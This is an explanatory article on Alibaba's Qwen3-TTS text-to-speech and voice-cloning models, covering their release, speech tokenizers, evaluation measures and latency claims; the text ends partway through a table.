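# Qwen3-TTS: Alibaba's open speech synthesis and voice-cloning models

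## What did Alibaba release in January 2026?

Qwen3-TTS is a family of text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. They come from Qwen, the team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba that also develops the Qwen language models. On 22 January 2026, Alibaba released five Qwen3-TTS models for anyone to download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The models generate speech in ten languages. Two can copy a person's voice from about three seconds of recording, two use ready-made voices, and one creates a new voice from a written description.

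Alibaba already sold all of these functions as online services. Starting in January, users could run such models on their own computers. Alibaba also published a technical report, which covers five more models that it has apparently never released.

### Basic concepts

Older TTS systems typically needed hours of recordings from one speaker to produce one voice. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu, He et al., 2026), current systems can already produce high-quality speech from a few seconds of audio.

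Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. The short clip that the user supplies is called the reference recording. Cloning is "zero-shot" when the voice was absent from the model's training data and the user does no further training. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, the software developer Willison describes recording himself reading the biography on his website, then having the model generate audio of him reading Alibaba's announcement. The slower alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a model on recordings of one speaker.

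With voice design, the user describes a voice in words and the model produces matching speech without needing a recording. One of Alibaba's sample descriptions begins "Male, 17 years old, tenor range, gaining confidence".

Qwen3-TTS generates speech much as a language model generates text, by predicting a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list. For text, these are mostly words and pieces of words. A digital recording is a long series of measurements of a sound wave, often 24,000 per second, which is too many for a language model to predict easily one by one. Qwen3-TTS therefore uses a speech tokenizer, a network that turns audio into a much shorter sequence of discrete codes and turns codes back into audio. The tokenizer picks its codes from a list called a codebook. The one Alibaba released divides speech into 12.5 steps per second, which explains the "12Hz" in the models'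 full names.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. With open weights, the developer publishes those numbers, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and pass it on. The usual alternative is an application programming interface (API), where customers send text to the company's servers, get audio back and pay by use. An API provider can check who is cloning whose voice and cut off a customer, but no one can do this once the weights are on a user's own machine. Willison noted that voice cloning was now open to anyone with a graphics processor and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser, since a free online demo offered it.

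### Three measures of generated speech

Most of the figures published about Qwen3-TTS use one of three measures.

Word error rate (WER) shows how often the generated speech departs from the text. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the tester compares the transcript with the original text. If S is the number of words replaced by other words, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of words in the original, then

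WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower WER is better. One wrong word in a text of 50 words gives a WER of 2%. On a standard English test, Hu and colleagues report 1.24% for the larger cloning model, or about one word in 80. Chinese has no spaces between words, so testers usually count characters instead. WER includes the recogniser's own mistakes, and it doesn't measure how natural the speech is, so a flat, robotic voice can score very well.

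Speaker similarity shows how close a clone is to the real voice. A separate network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. If a is the embedding of the clone and b that of the real speaker, then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. It equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when they have nothing in common, so a higher score is better. In Alibaba's English test, the larger cloning model scored 0.775 and a commercial model from the American company ElevenLabs scored 0.613. Scores are comparable only when the same network produced the embeddings. A score of 0.775 does not mean a clone is "77.5% identical" or that 77.5% of listeners would accept it.

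Real-time factor (RTF) is the computing time divided by the length of the audio produced. Hu and colleagues report an RTF of 0.313 for the 1.7B model when it handles one request at a time, which means it needs 3.13 seconds to generate 10 seconds of speech. An RTF below 1 is fast enough for live playback because the model produces audio faster than it plays. The figure depends on the hardware and the load, and rises to 0.463 with six requests at once.

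### The five models and the tokenizer

The project page from Qwen (2026) dates the release to 22 January and lists one tokenizer and five models. The table leaves out the common part of the names, which in full look like Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B-Base.

| Model | What it does | Accepts style instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B Base | Clones a voice from a reference recording; also a starting point for fine-tuning | No |
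| 1.7B CustomVoice | Generates speech in one of nine preset voices | Yes |
| 1.7B VoiceDesign | Creates a voice from a written description | Yes |
| 0.6B Base | Same functions as 1.7B Base | No |
| 0.6B CustomVoice | Same nine preset voices | No (Alibaba's pages conflict) |

All five models can stream, which means they start delivering audio before they finish the text. The tokenizer is a separate download, so developers can use it without the speech models to compress recordings into codes or prepare training data.

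"1.7B" and "0.6B" stand for 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, recommends the larger size for quality and control and the smaller one as a compromise between performance and efficiency. The labels are approximate. Qwen's page for the smaller Base model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, lists 0.9 billion parameters. Qwen3-TTS builds on the Qwen3 language models, which include sizes of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the labels probably leave out the components specific to speech.

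A style instruction is a short note on delivery that the user adds to the text, such as "Very happy" or a request for an angry tone. Alibaba's documentation is inconsistent about whether this works with the 0.6B CustomVoice model. The instruction box for this model is empty in the feature tables in the technical report and on the project page, but Qwen advertises natural-language style control on the model's Hugging Face page and includes sample code with an instruction to sound angry. The tables are the better guide because they compare the models side by side and are consistent across two documents, whereas the Hugging Face text closely follows the description of the larger model. The 1.7B version is the safer choice for anyone who needs reliable control over delivery.

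None of the documents describe such an option for the Base models. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026), a software developer making voices for a computer game, could clone a voice but found no documented way to make the clone whisper or sound sad. As a partial workaround for invented characters, Alibaba suggests generating a clip in the right style with VoiceDesign, then using it as the reference recording for Base. This keeps the character's voice consistent across many lines, but the user can no longer direct each line separately.

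The ten languages are Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian. Each preset voice works in all ten, though Qwen recommends using a voice in its native language for the best quality.

| Preset voice | Character | Native language |
|---|---|---|
| Vivian | Young woman, bright and slightly edgy | Chinese |
| Serena | Young woman, warm and gentle | Chinese |
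| Uncle_Fu | Older man, low and mellow | Chinese |
| Dylan | Young man, clear and natural | Chinese (Beijing dialect) |
| Eric | Man, lively and slightly husky | Chinese (Sichuan dialect) |
| Ryan | Man, dynamic and rhythmic | English |
| Aiden | American man, sunny | English |
| Ono_Anna | Woman, light and playful | Japanese |
| Sohee | Woman, warm and expressive | Korean |

Five of the nine preset voices are Chinese, and six of the ten languages have no native voice. A user who wants a native German or Spanish voice has to clone or design one.

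The downloads are small for current AI models. Willison gives sizes of 4.54 GB for the 1.7B Base model and 2.52 GB for the 0.6B Base model. Alibaba distributes the files through Hugging Face and ModelScope, the site it recommends to users in mainland China. A Python package downloads them automatically on first use.

Uptake was quick. By 4 February 2026, thirteen days after the release, the project had 6,807 stars (bookmarks) and 824 forks (copies for further development) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Qwen3-TTS* (2026) on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In late August, Hugging Face showed 1,343,473 downloads over the previous month for Qwen's 0.6B CustomVoice model and 534,049 for the 0.6B Base model. One automated system can download the same model many times, so the download figures are not counts of people.

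### The missing 25Hz models

Hu and colleagues describe ten models, of which Alibaba released five. The other five use a second tokenizer, which produces one code per step at 25 steps per second. They are Base and CustomVoice in both sizes, plus a 1.7B model named VoiceEditing.

In the paper's abstract, Qwen promises both tokenizers and the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and in the introduction it describes releasing "the complete family". Alibaba did not release the complete family on 22 January. It announced that it had opened the whole "multi-codebook" series, a term that covers only the 12Hz models. On the project page, Qwen promised the other models "in the near future".

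There is no sign that the promised models were ever released. A copy of the project page from May 2026 still included the promise, and its only news item was the January release. On 29 October 2026, Ronacher listed just three kinds of model: Base, CustomVoice and VoiceDesign. This is indirect evidence, because Ronacher was choosing a tool for a game, not checking Alibaba's promises. But the technical report marks only one of the ten models, VoiceEditing, as supporting both voice cloning and instruction following. Ronacher was looking for that combination and did not find it, so VoiceEditing was probably not available.

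In July 2026, Alibaba launched a newer speech model, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, according to Yicai's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026). The company offers the model through its API, according to *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, a post from Tongyi Lab, an Alibaba research group.

Because of this gap, users cannot direct a cloned voice in the way the paper describes. They also lack the models that did best on long texts. In Alibaba's own test on English texts of up to 2,000 words, the 25Hz model had a WER below 1.6%, compared with 2.8% for the 12Hz model. Many of the paper's results come from models that outsiders cannot download and test, so anyone relying on a result for "Qwen3-TTS" needs to check the full model name first.

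### Alibaba's earlier speech models

Hu and colleagues introduce Qwen3-TTS as "the first text-to-speech model in the Qwen series". Alibaba's own records contradict this.

Alibaba was offering a service called Qwen-TTS by mid-2025. LatestLY's *Qwen-TTS, New Speech Model Launched by Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reproduces the Qwen team's launch post of 30 June, which advertised seven voices in Chinese and English and three Chinese dialects. Alibaba Cloud's product documentation, *Speech synthesis* (2025), lists a version of the model from as early as 10 April.

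A second service, Qwen3-TTS-Flash, followed in September 2025. Willison noted at the time that it was available only through the API, without open weights. By December it covered the same ten languages as the later open models and offered 49 voices. These included native-sounding speakers of German, French, Russian, Spanish and Italian, which the open release's nine presets lack. Several names, including Vivian, Ryan, Aiden and Sohee, appear in both sets, so Alibaba probably drew the open presets from its commercial voices.

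Alibaba also offered cloning and voice design to paying customers before the open release. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* (2025) lists a cloning service on 27 November 2025, which needed just over five seconds of audio, and a voice design service on 16 December. Another hosted model, also released before the open models, cut the recording needed for cloning to three seconds, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new Qwen models can clone voices from three seconds of audio*. It is unclear whether the hosted and downloadable models have the same weights.

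Qwen3-TTS appears to be the first open-weight Qwen model built solely for text-to-speech, though not the first that could produce speech. Qwen2.5-Omni, released in March 2025 with two voices, and Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025, were open models that could answer in speech, but they were general assistants that also took in images, audio and video.

Alibaba had a longer record in speech synthesis outside the Qwen series. Its CosyVoice models go back to July 2024, with a second version in December 2024 and a third in May 2025. The first was already a multilingual zero-shot system, and the second added streaming. The two lines share some staff, including Hangrui Hu, who is the first-listed author of the Qwen3-TTS paper and also an author of the original CosyVoice paper. The Qwen3-TTS paper compares the new models with CosyVoice. On the standard cloning test, the larger Qwen3-TTS Base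 model made fewer errors than CosyVoice 3 in English (1.24% against 1.45%) but slightly more in Chinese (0.77% against 0.71%).

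## How is speech turned into tokens and back?

A language model would need 240,000 prediction steps to generate ten seconds of raw audio at 24,000 measurements per second, and a single measurement contains almost no information about the words. A second of English speech takes only three or four tokens as text, according to *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research lab Kyutai.

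A speech tokenizer narrows this gap with an encoder, which replaces each short frame of the recording with one or more codes, and a decoder, which turns the codes back into sound. The language model works only with these codes, so it can control only the features of the speech that they record.

Discrete codes are common, but some systems, including VibeVoice and VoxCPM, attach a small diffusion network to the language model and generate continuous numbers instead, as the developer MOSI.AI explains in *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026). The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* says Alibaba chose discrete codes so that the speech model would fit together with large language models and start speaking quickly.

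### Semantic and acoustic codes

Semantic codes mainly carry what is said, and usually come from networks trained to recognise speech or find patterns in it. Acoustic codes mainly carry how the speech sounds, and come from networks trained to reproduce a recording as closely as possible.

*AudioLM* (2022), which introduced an early language model for audio, tested this division by keeping the semantic codes of real recordings and generating new acoustic codes to go with them. Transcripts of the resulting audio closely matched the original transcripts, even though the recording environment and background noise could differ, so the wording was in the semantic codes.

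Semantic and acoustic codes each cause problems when used alone. Semantic codes leave out much of the timbre, rhythm and intonation, so the speech lacks expression. Acoustic codes include details such as room echo and microphone noise, which the model has to predict even though the text doesn't determine them. Each predicted code becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small errors can build up over a long passage.

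Hu and colleagues say they found both problems in practice, but they report no experiment comparing the three options. The survey *LLMs Meet Multimodal Generation and Editing* (2024) offers some support, reporting that the AudioLM researchers trained a model on acoustic codes alone and did not get speech with a consistent meaning. The problem is probably milder in a text-to-speech model, which has text to follow, as that model did not.

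Both of Alibaba's tokenizers encode the two kinds of information. The 12Hz tokenizer uses separate codes for them, while the 25Hz tokenizer puts both in a single code.

### The 12Hz tokenizer

Alibaba modelled this tokenizer on Mimi, the speech codec (compressor and decompressor) that Kyutai built for its voice assistant Moshi. Both produce 12.5 frames per second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds of sound, or 1,920 measurements at 24 kHz. The encoder summarises each frame as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in Mimi). It then describes that vector with 16 codes, each from its own codebook of 2,048 entries.

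A low frame rate keeps the sequence short for the language model, but each frame then has to hold more information. *Q-SPT* (2026) reports that an existing codec's word error rate rose from 5.19% to 48.95% when its frame rate was cut from 12.5 to 6.25 frames per second and only the first code of each frame was used. The paper's own design avoided most of that increase.

#### The semantic code

The first of the 16 codes is the semantic one. To make it carry linguistic content, Alibaba used WavLM, a speech network from Microsoft, as a "teacher" during training. In Mimi, as Défossez and colleagues describe it, WavLM produces a vector for each stretch of audio, and training pushes the vector for Mimi's first code to point in the same direction. WavLM also needs the audio that follows each stretch, but the finished tokenizer runs without WavLM.

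The Mimi experiments also show that this reduces audio quality. The researchers measured how often the first code confused similar sounds, such as "beg" and "bag", and asked listeners to rate the reconstructed audio out of 100. Without WavLM, the confusion rate was 23.3% and the listener score was 65.9. With WavLM guiding the first layer of a single stack of codes, confusion fell to 6.5%, but the listener score also fell, to 57.8. The first layer was no longer trained to match the sound, and the later layers could only correct what it left over.

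Kyutai addressed this by separating the semantic code from the stack, running the two in parallel, and adding their outputs. This recovered most of the lost quality, with 8.1% confusion and a listener score of 64.0. Alibaba adopted the same split, with one semantic codebook and 15 acoustic layers, compared with one and seven in Mimi's standard setting.

#### The 15 acoustic codes

The acoustic codes use residual vector quantization (RVQ). Vector quantization replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. In RVQ, the first layer makes a rough match, and each later layer encodes the error that remains after the layers before it. *SoundStream* (2021) applied this older technique to a neural audio codec.

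Suppose the encoder produces the vector (7.4, −2.9). Real vectors are far longer, but the procedure is the same. With three layers it might go like this:

| Layer | Vector to encode | Nearest codebook entry | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.4, −2.9) | (8, −4) | (−0.6, 1.1) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 1.1) | (−1, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

The tokenizer stores only the three entry numbers. To decode them, it looks up the entries and adds them: (8, −4) + (−1, 1) + (0.5, 0) = (7.5, −3). The result is close to the original vector but not identical. In general, if r₀ is the original vector and cₖ is the entry that layer k selects, then

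rₖ = rₖ₋₁ − cₖ

and the reconstruction is c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₅.

Using several codebooks allows more combinations than any single codebook could store. Fifteen codebooks of 2,048 entries hold 30,720 entries in total, which is easy to store, but they allow 2,048¹⁵ (or 2¹⁶⁵) combinations for each frame.

*CleanCodec* (Kwek, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what the later layers of Alibaba's tokenizer contribute by encoding English audiobook recordings, discarding some of the codes and decoding the rest.

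| Codes kept per frame | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 7.9% |

With only four codes left, a speech recogniser still got more than nine words in ten right, but the speaker's voice was largely lost. This fits the intended design, where the first code carries the words and later codes fill in the sound. The test may exaggerate the loss, because the tokenizer may not have been trained to work with missing codes. Kyutai trained Mimi to do this, but Alibaba doesn't mention doing the same.

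#### Adversarial training

The encoder, codebooks and decoder are trained together. One training goal is for the output to match the mel-spectrogram of the original audio. A mel-spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has in each frequency band over time, with the bands spaced roughly to match human hearing. A network trained only on this goal tends to average over fine details it can't predict reliably, which can make the output sound dull or metallic.

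Alibaba therefore added a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real recordings from reconstructions. The tokenizer, in the role of "generator", learns to produce reconstructions that the discriminator scores as real. Hu and colleagues do not print their formulas, but the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another speech model, gives a common version. If x is a real recording, x̂ its reconstruction and D the discriminator's score, then for one discriminator

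discriminator loss = (1 − D(x))² + D(x̂)²

generator loss = (1 − D(x̂))²

Training reduces both losses. The discriminator's loss is lowest when it scores real recordings 1 and reconstructions 0, while the generator's is lowest when the discriminator scores its reconstructions 1.

#### The decoder

The decoder is a small, causal convolutional network, so each piece of output depends only on current and earlier codes. It can turn the 16 codes for a frame into 80 milliseconds of sound as soon as they are ready. Hu and colleagues attribute the decoder's simplicity to the larger number of codes. Sixteen per frame describe the sound closely enough that the decoder needs neither a diffusion model nor a separate speaker embedding.

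### The 25Hz tokenizer

The 25Hz tokenizer produces one code every 40 milliseconds, chosen from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Alibaba built it in two training stages from Qwen2-Audio, its earlier model for understanding audio.

In the first stage, the researchers inserted a quantization layer partway through the audio encoder and continued training the model on speech recognition. The rest of the model received the recording only through the codes this layer produced, so the codes came to preserve the wording. In the second stage, they added a decoder that rebuilds the mel-spectrogram from the codes and trained the whole model further, which forced the codes to carry acoustic information too.

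Hu and colleagues used a speech recognition test to measure the effect on the wording. They compared their tokenizer with the S3 tokenizer of Alibaba's CosyVoice models on two public collections of recordings, Common Voice and Fleurs. The word error rate in this test measures how well a recogniser can recover the text directly from the codes, without any speech generation.

| Test set | S3 tokenizer, 25 codes per second | 25Hz tokenizer after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
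|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, English | 10.67% | 7.51% | 10.40% |
| Common Voice, Chinese | 7.29% | 10.73% | 14.99% |
| Fleurs, English | 6.58% | 3.07% | 4.14% |
| Fleurs, Chinese | 4.43% | 4.23% | 4.67% |

Adding acoustic detail raised the error rate on all four sets, by more than a third on three of them. Each frame has only one code, so space used for the sound of the voice can't be used for the words. Hu and colleagues call this a "mild drop" and a deliberate trade-off that benefits speech generation. They don't report how well a model generates speech from the stage 1 codes, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The finished tokenizer still beat S3 in English, but on Common Voice Chinese its error rate was twice S3's.

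Two networks turn these codes back into audio. The first, a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching, starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a realistic mel-spectrogram, guided by the codes. One code per frame leaves out many details of the sound, so this network fills in plausible ones. The second network, a modified BigVGAN vocoder, converts the mel-spectrogram into a sound wave.

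Both networks need to look ahead in their input. The diffusion transformer works on blocks of eight codes, and for each block it uses the three previous blocks and the next one. (The paper calls this a four-block window, but the blocks it lists add up to five.) It cannot start on the first block until the language model has generated 16 codes, enough for 640 milliseconds of speech. BigVGAN then needs another 130 milliseconds of mel-spectrogram beyond the point it is converting. Looking ahead makes the joins between blocks smoother but delays the first sound. This delay is one reason Alibaba developed the 12Hz tokenizer.

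### How much information do the codes carry?

A codebook with 2,048 entries needs 11 bits to identify one of them, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. A codebook with 32,768 entries needs 15 bits. The bitrate is the number of frames per second, times the codes per frame, times the bits per code:

12Hz tokenizer: 12.5 × 16 × 11 = 2,200 bits per second

25Hz tokenizer: 25 × 1 × 15 = 375 bits per second

The tokenizers' names are misleading, because the one with half as many frames per second carries almost six times as much information. Each of its frames holds 176 bits, compared with 15 for the other tokenizer.

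Uncompressed audio at 24 kHz, with the usual 16 bits per measurement, takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second.

| | Uncompressed | 12Hz tokenizer | 25Hz tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 24,000 measurements | 12.5 | 25 |
| Codes per second | – | 200 | 25 |
| Bits per second | 384,000 | 2,200 | 375 |
| Compression | 1 | about 175 times | 1,024 times |
| Size of ten seconds | 480,000 bytes | 2,750 bytes | about 470 bytes |

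The words account for very little of this bitrate. English speech has three or four text tokens per second, at about 15 bits each, so a transcript comes to roughly 45 to 60 bits per second. Even the 25Hz tokenizer can encode more than the words, but it has much less capacity left for the voice, the delivery and the background.

### How close is the reconstruction to the original?

To test the 12Hz tokenizer, Hu and colleagues encoded and decoded 2,620 clips from the cleanest-sounding part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The test does not involve the language model. The table compares the results with Mimi's at the same frame rate, number of codes and codebook size.

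| Measure | What it measures | 12Hz tokenizer | Mimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ, wideband | Predicted listener rating, from a comparison of the copy with the original; about 4.6 at best | 3.21 | 2.88 |
| PESQ, narrowband | The same for the frequency range of a traditional phone call | 3.68 | 3.42 |
| STOI | Predicted intelligibility, from the correlation between copy and original over short stretches; 1 at best | 0.96 | 0.94 |
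| UTMOS | Naturalness from 1 to 5, which a network predicts from the copy alone | 4.16 | 3.87 |
| Speaker similarity | How close the voice in the copy is to the original voice; 1 at best | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The 12Hz tokenizer also scored higher than the other five tokenizers in the comparison. Three of those run at 1,000 bits per second or less, so they use less than half as many bits to encode speech. Mimi and the FireRedTTS 2 tokenizer, which also runs at 2,200 bits per second, are more informative comparisons. FireRedTTS 2 reached 2.73 on wideband PESQ and 0.87 on similarity. Alibaba's lead over Mimi may be partly due to size. The Qwen tokenizer has about 170 million parameters, according to MOSI.AI, while Mimi's download page lists 96.2 million.

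MOSI.AI, which develops a competing tokenizer, repeated the English test and got nearly the same results: a wideband PESQ of 3.19 and a similarity of 0.95. On Chinese recordings from another collection, the scores fell to 2.62 and 0.88. The other tokenizers also did worse in Chinese, so the Chinese recordings may be harder to reproduce. MOSI.AI's own tokenizer had higher PESQ scores, 3.41 in English and 2.96 in Chinese, at a slightly lower bitrate, but it has 1.6 billion parameters.

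All of these scores come from software, and they can be inaccurate. UTMOS measures naturalness, not accuracy, so a copy can score higher than the original. In the test by Kwek and colleagues, the 12Hz tokenizer's copies scored 4.27 and the original recordings 4.20. PESQ scores are unreliable when the copy and the original are not aligned in time, as *From Hallucination to Articulation* (2026) notes. The Mimi researchers found that training Mimi with only the adversarial goals lowered its score on VisQOL, another automatic measure, from 2.82 to 1.84 but raised listeners' ratings from 58.8 to 81.0 out of 100.

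Listening tests are therefore more reliable, but Hu and colleagues do not report one for the tokenizer. MOSI.AI ran one and found the Qwen tokenizer's quality competitive with that of its own tokenizer at a comparable bitrate.

There are no published reconstruction scores for the 25Hz tokenizer, but similar designs lose a good deal of the speaker's voice. In *Scaling Speech Tokenizers with Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), two other tokenizers with a single codebook and 25 frames per second, one of them CosyVoice's, scored 0.465 and 0.597 for voice similarity, compared with 0.730 for real speech.

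#### Is it "near-lossless"?

Alibaba Cloud calls the 12Hz tokenizer's preservation of speaker information "near-lossless", based on the similarity score of 0.95. This must mean that the voice remains recognisably the same, because no tokenizer that shrinks audio 175 times restores every measurement exactly, as lossless compression does.

That description is fair for clean English recordings but weaker elsewhere. The network that produced the 0.95 is built on WavLM, the tokenizer's teacher, which could favour Alibaba's result, although Mimi had the same teacher and scored lower. Kwek and colleagues measured 0.90 with a different network, which they chose because it separates tokenizers more clearly. MOSI.AI measured 0.88 in Chinese. None of these figures can be compared with the cloning score of 0.775 from Alibaba's English test. Reconstruction tests compare a recording with a copy of itself,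 while cloning tests compare new speech with an earlier recording, and even two genuine recordings of one person differ.

Calling the overall sound "near-lossless" would be an overstatement. A wideband PESQ of 3.21 is well below the maximum, and newer codecs get much closer. *SemiCodec* (2026), which does not rely on discrete codes alone, reached 4.03 on a noisier set of LibriSpeech clips. Alibaba Cloud also says the tokenizer "fully preserves" the acoustic environment and paralinguistic information (such as tone and emotion), but its published tests use clean audiobook readings and do not measure either.

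## How does the model generate speech, and how quickly?

Qwen3-TTS generates speech by predicting the 16 codes that describe each 80 milliseconds of sound, or 200 codes per second. For live use, it must do this faster than the audio plays and start soon after the request. Alibaba advertises a delay of 97 milliseconds before the first audio, which it measured on its own internal software. But people who downloaded the models in January 2026 had no official way to hear any audio before the whole clip was ready.

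### From text to sound

Three networks work in sequence to produce each 80-millisecond frame of sound. The backbone, which is the main language model, predicts the frame's first code. The smaller multi-token prediction (MTP) module predicts the other 15, and the tokenizer's decoder turns all 16 into sound. Developers also call these networks the talker, the code predictor and Code2Wav, respectively. According to *Faster Qwen3-TTS*, the documentation of a community package that speeds up the models, the backbone has 28 layers and the MTP module has five.

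For example, the sentence "The train leaves at nine." is about six text tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. If it takes 1.6 seconds to say, the model has to generate 20 frames.

A simple way to give a language model this task is to put all the text first and the audio codes after it, in one long line. Qwen3-TTS instead uses what the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* calls a dual-track representation, in which text and audio run side by side. At each step, the backbone takes in one text token and the 16 codes of the previous frame, as VoxServe (2026), an outside project that makes software for running speech models, explains. In simplified form, the example goes like this:

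| Step | New text | Audio codes fed back | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none | Frame 1 (0–80 ms) |
| 2 | train | Frame 1 | Frame 2 (80–160 ms) |
| 3 | leaves | Frame 2 | Frame 3 (160–240 ms) |
| 4 | at | Frame 3 | Frame 4 (240–320 ms) |
| 5 | nine | Frame 4 | Frame 5 (320–400 ms) |
| 6 | . | Frame 5 | Frame 6 (400–480 ms) |
| 7 | none | Frame 6 | Frame 7 (480–560 ms) |
| … | none | … | … |
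| 20 | none | Frame 19 | Frame 20 (1,520–1,600 ms) |

Any style instruction or voice information comes before step 1. The backbone keeps the earlier text and audio in its context, so it can continue generating speech after the text ends. It stops when it predicts an end marker instead of a speech code.

The text track runs ahead of the voice because the model can take in 12.5 text tokens for each second of audio it generates, at least three times as many as a second of English speech contains. In the example, the model has the whole sentence after generating 480 milliseconds of audio, which covers only the first word or two. This should help with intonation, which often depends on later words.

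The main benefit of the dual-track design is that the model can start generating speech before the text is complete, which is useful in a voice assistant where another language model is still writing the answer. Qwen says that the first audio can follow "immediately after a single character is input". One text token is enough to start the first frame, but the first packet in Alibaba's speed test contains four frames, and the model can take in up to four text tokens while it generates them. If the text arrives more slowly than the model generates audio, the software has to pause that request until more text arrives. VoxServe has a separate scheduler for this.

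When the text is already complete, feeding it in gradually is no faster than feeding it in all at once. *Faster Qwen3-TTS* reports a delay of about 159 milliseconds for both methods on an RTX 4090 graphics card. By default, Qwen's code feeds the text in gradually for the Base models and all at once for CustomVoice and VoiceDesign.

### The MTP module

If the backbone itself predicted the 16 codes of a frame one after another, it would have to run 200 times for each second of speech. It could predict all 16 at once, which would be fast, but most of the codes describe the error left by the codes before them, so the right choice for one depends on the others.

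Qwen3-TTS runs the backbone once per frame and leaves the rest to the MTP module. If q₁ to q₁₆ are the codes of a frame and h is the backbone's internal state at that step, then the probability of the frame is

P(q₁ | text so far, earlier frames) × P(q₂ | h, q₁) × P(q₃ | h, q₁, q₂) × … × P(q₁₆ | h, q₁, …, q₁₅)

The backbone supplies the first factor and the MTP module supplies the other 15. The module predicts its codes one at a time, despite the name "multi-token prediction". It starts afresh with each frame, so it never handles more than about 16 items, according to *Speech Generation on vLLM-Omni*, a design document for another program that runs the models.

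Running the 28-layer backbone 200 times would take 5,600 layer computations per second of speech. The MTP module reduces this to about 1,290 (12.5 × 28 + 187.5 × 5).

The MTP module still takes much of the time because it runs so often. *Faster Qwen3-TTS* reports timings for the 0.6B model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. In the accelerated version, each frame took 54 milliseconds: 12 for the backbone, 26 for the MTP module and 16 for other overhead. That is fast enough for live speech, since a frame plays for 80 milliseconds.

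The module is also sensitive to rounding. Developers at vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, sped it up with low-precision arithmetic (vLLM, 2026, *Engineering TTS Inference in vLLM-Omni*). They found that small differences from the original code built up over dozens of steps and could affect the sound, so they moved some of the calculations back to higher precision.

The decoder can process each frame as soon as it is finished, but it needs the codes of earlier frames to join the audio smoothly. vLLM's software supplies 25 earlier frames, or two seconds of audio, each time it decodes a new piece. When a user clones a voice from a recording and its transcript, the earlier codes must include those of the recording. Otherwise, according to *Faster Qwen3-TTS*, the decoder produces the wrong voice even when the codes are correct.

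### Where the 97 milliseconds come from

First-packet latency is the time from the request to the first piece of playable audio. Alibaba calculates it by adding the time the language model needs to generate the codes for the first packet to the time the decoder needs to turn them into sound. In the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, the sums for a single request are:

0.6B model: 93 ms + 4 ms = 97 ms

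1.7B model: 97 ms + 4 ms = 101 ms

The advertised 97 milliseconds is therefore the total for the smaller model. The larger model's results also include a figure of 97 milliseconds, but that figure excludes decoding.

A single frame would be enough to produce sound. Alibaba puts four frames in a packet, or 320 milliseconds of speech, because handling many tiny packets adds overhead. It also lists a language-model time of 21 milliseconds "per packet" for the 1.7B model once generation is under way. If this is really the time per frame, the first-packet figure breaks down as follows:

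13 ms of setup + 4 × 21 ms = 97 ms

97 ms + 4 ms of decoding = 101 ms

This is a reconstruction, not a calculation that Alibaba published. The remaining 13 milliseconds probably cover processing the prompt. For the 0.6B model, the same method gives 17 + 4 × 19 + 4 = 97 milliseconds.

The real-time factor (RTF) also suggests that the "per packet" times are times per frame, although the text defines a packet as four frames. The 1.7B model's RTF is 0.313, which matches 25 milliseconds of computing for each 80-millisecond frame ((21 + 4) / 80 = 0.3125). If those 25 milliseconds produced a full 320-millisecond packet, the RTF would be 0.078. The other five results for the 12Hz models also fit 80 milliseconds, allowing for rounding.

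Outside measurements also suggest that the 21 milliseconds does not cover four frames. If it did, the language model would need only about 5 milliseconds per frame. The best result in *Speech Generation on vLLM-Omni* for a model of the same size works out at about 10 milliseconds per frame on an H200, a powerful data-centre processor.

The first-packet figure implies that the decoder handles four frames together in 4 milliseconds, which would give an RTF of (4 × 21 + 4) / 320 = 0.275. The reported RTF is different. Alibaba may have decoded one frame at a time when it measured the RTF, or counted the decoding time once for every frame.

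Alibaba ran the test on an internal version of vLLM and describes the hardware only as "a single typical computational resource". Without the name of the processor, nobody can repeat the test exactly. The sum leaves out network delay and the time another language model needs to write the text.

The first packet may also contain only silence. JuanPZuluaga (2026), the developer who wrote the streaming code for vLLM's software, points out in *Streaming output* that the model can begin with a silent stretch. A person talking to a voice assistant built on Qwen3-TTS would therefore usually wait longer than 97 milliseconds to hear it speak.

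### Delay under load, with and without diffusion

Alibaba also tested performance with three and six simultaneous requests, and included the unreleased 25Hz models. Those models generate one code per step, so they don't need an MTP module, but they depend on a diffusion network to produce the sound.

| Model | First-packet latency with 1, 3 and 6 requests | RTF with 1, 3 and 6 requests |
|---|---|---|
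| 12Hz, 0.6B | 97, 179 and 299 ms | 0.288, 0.338 and 0.434 |
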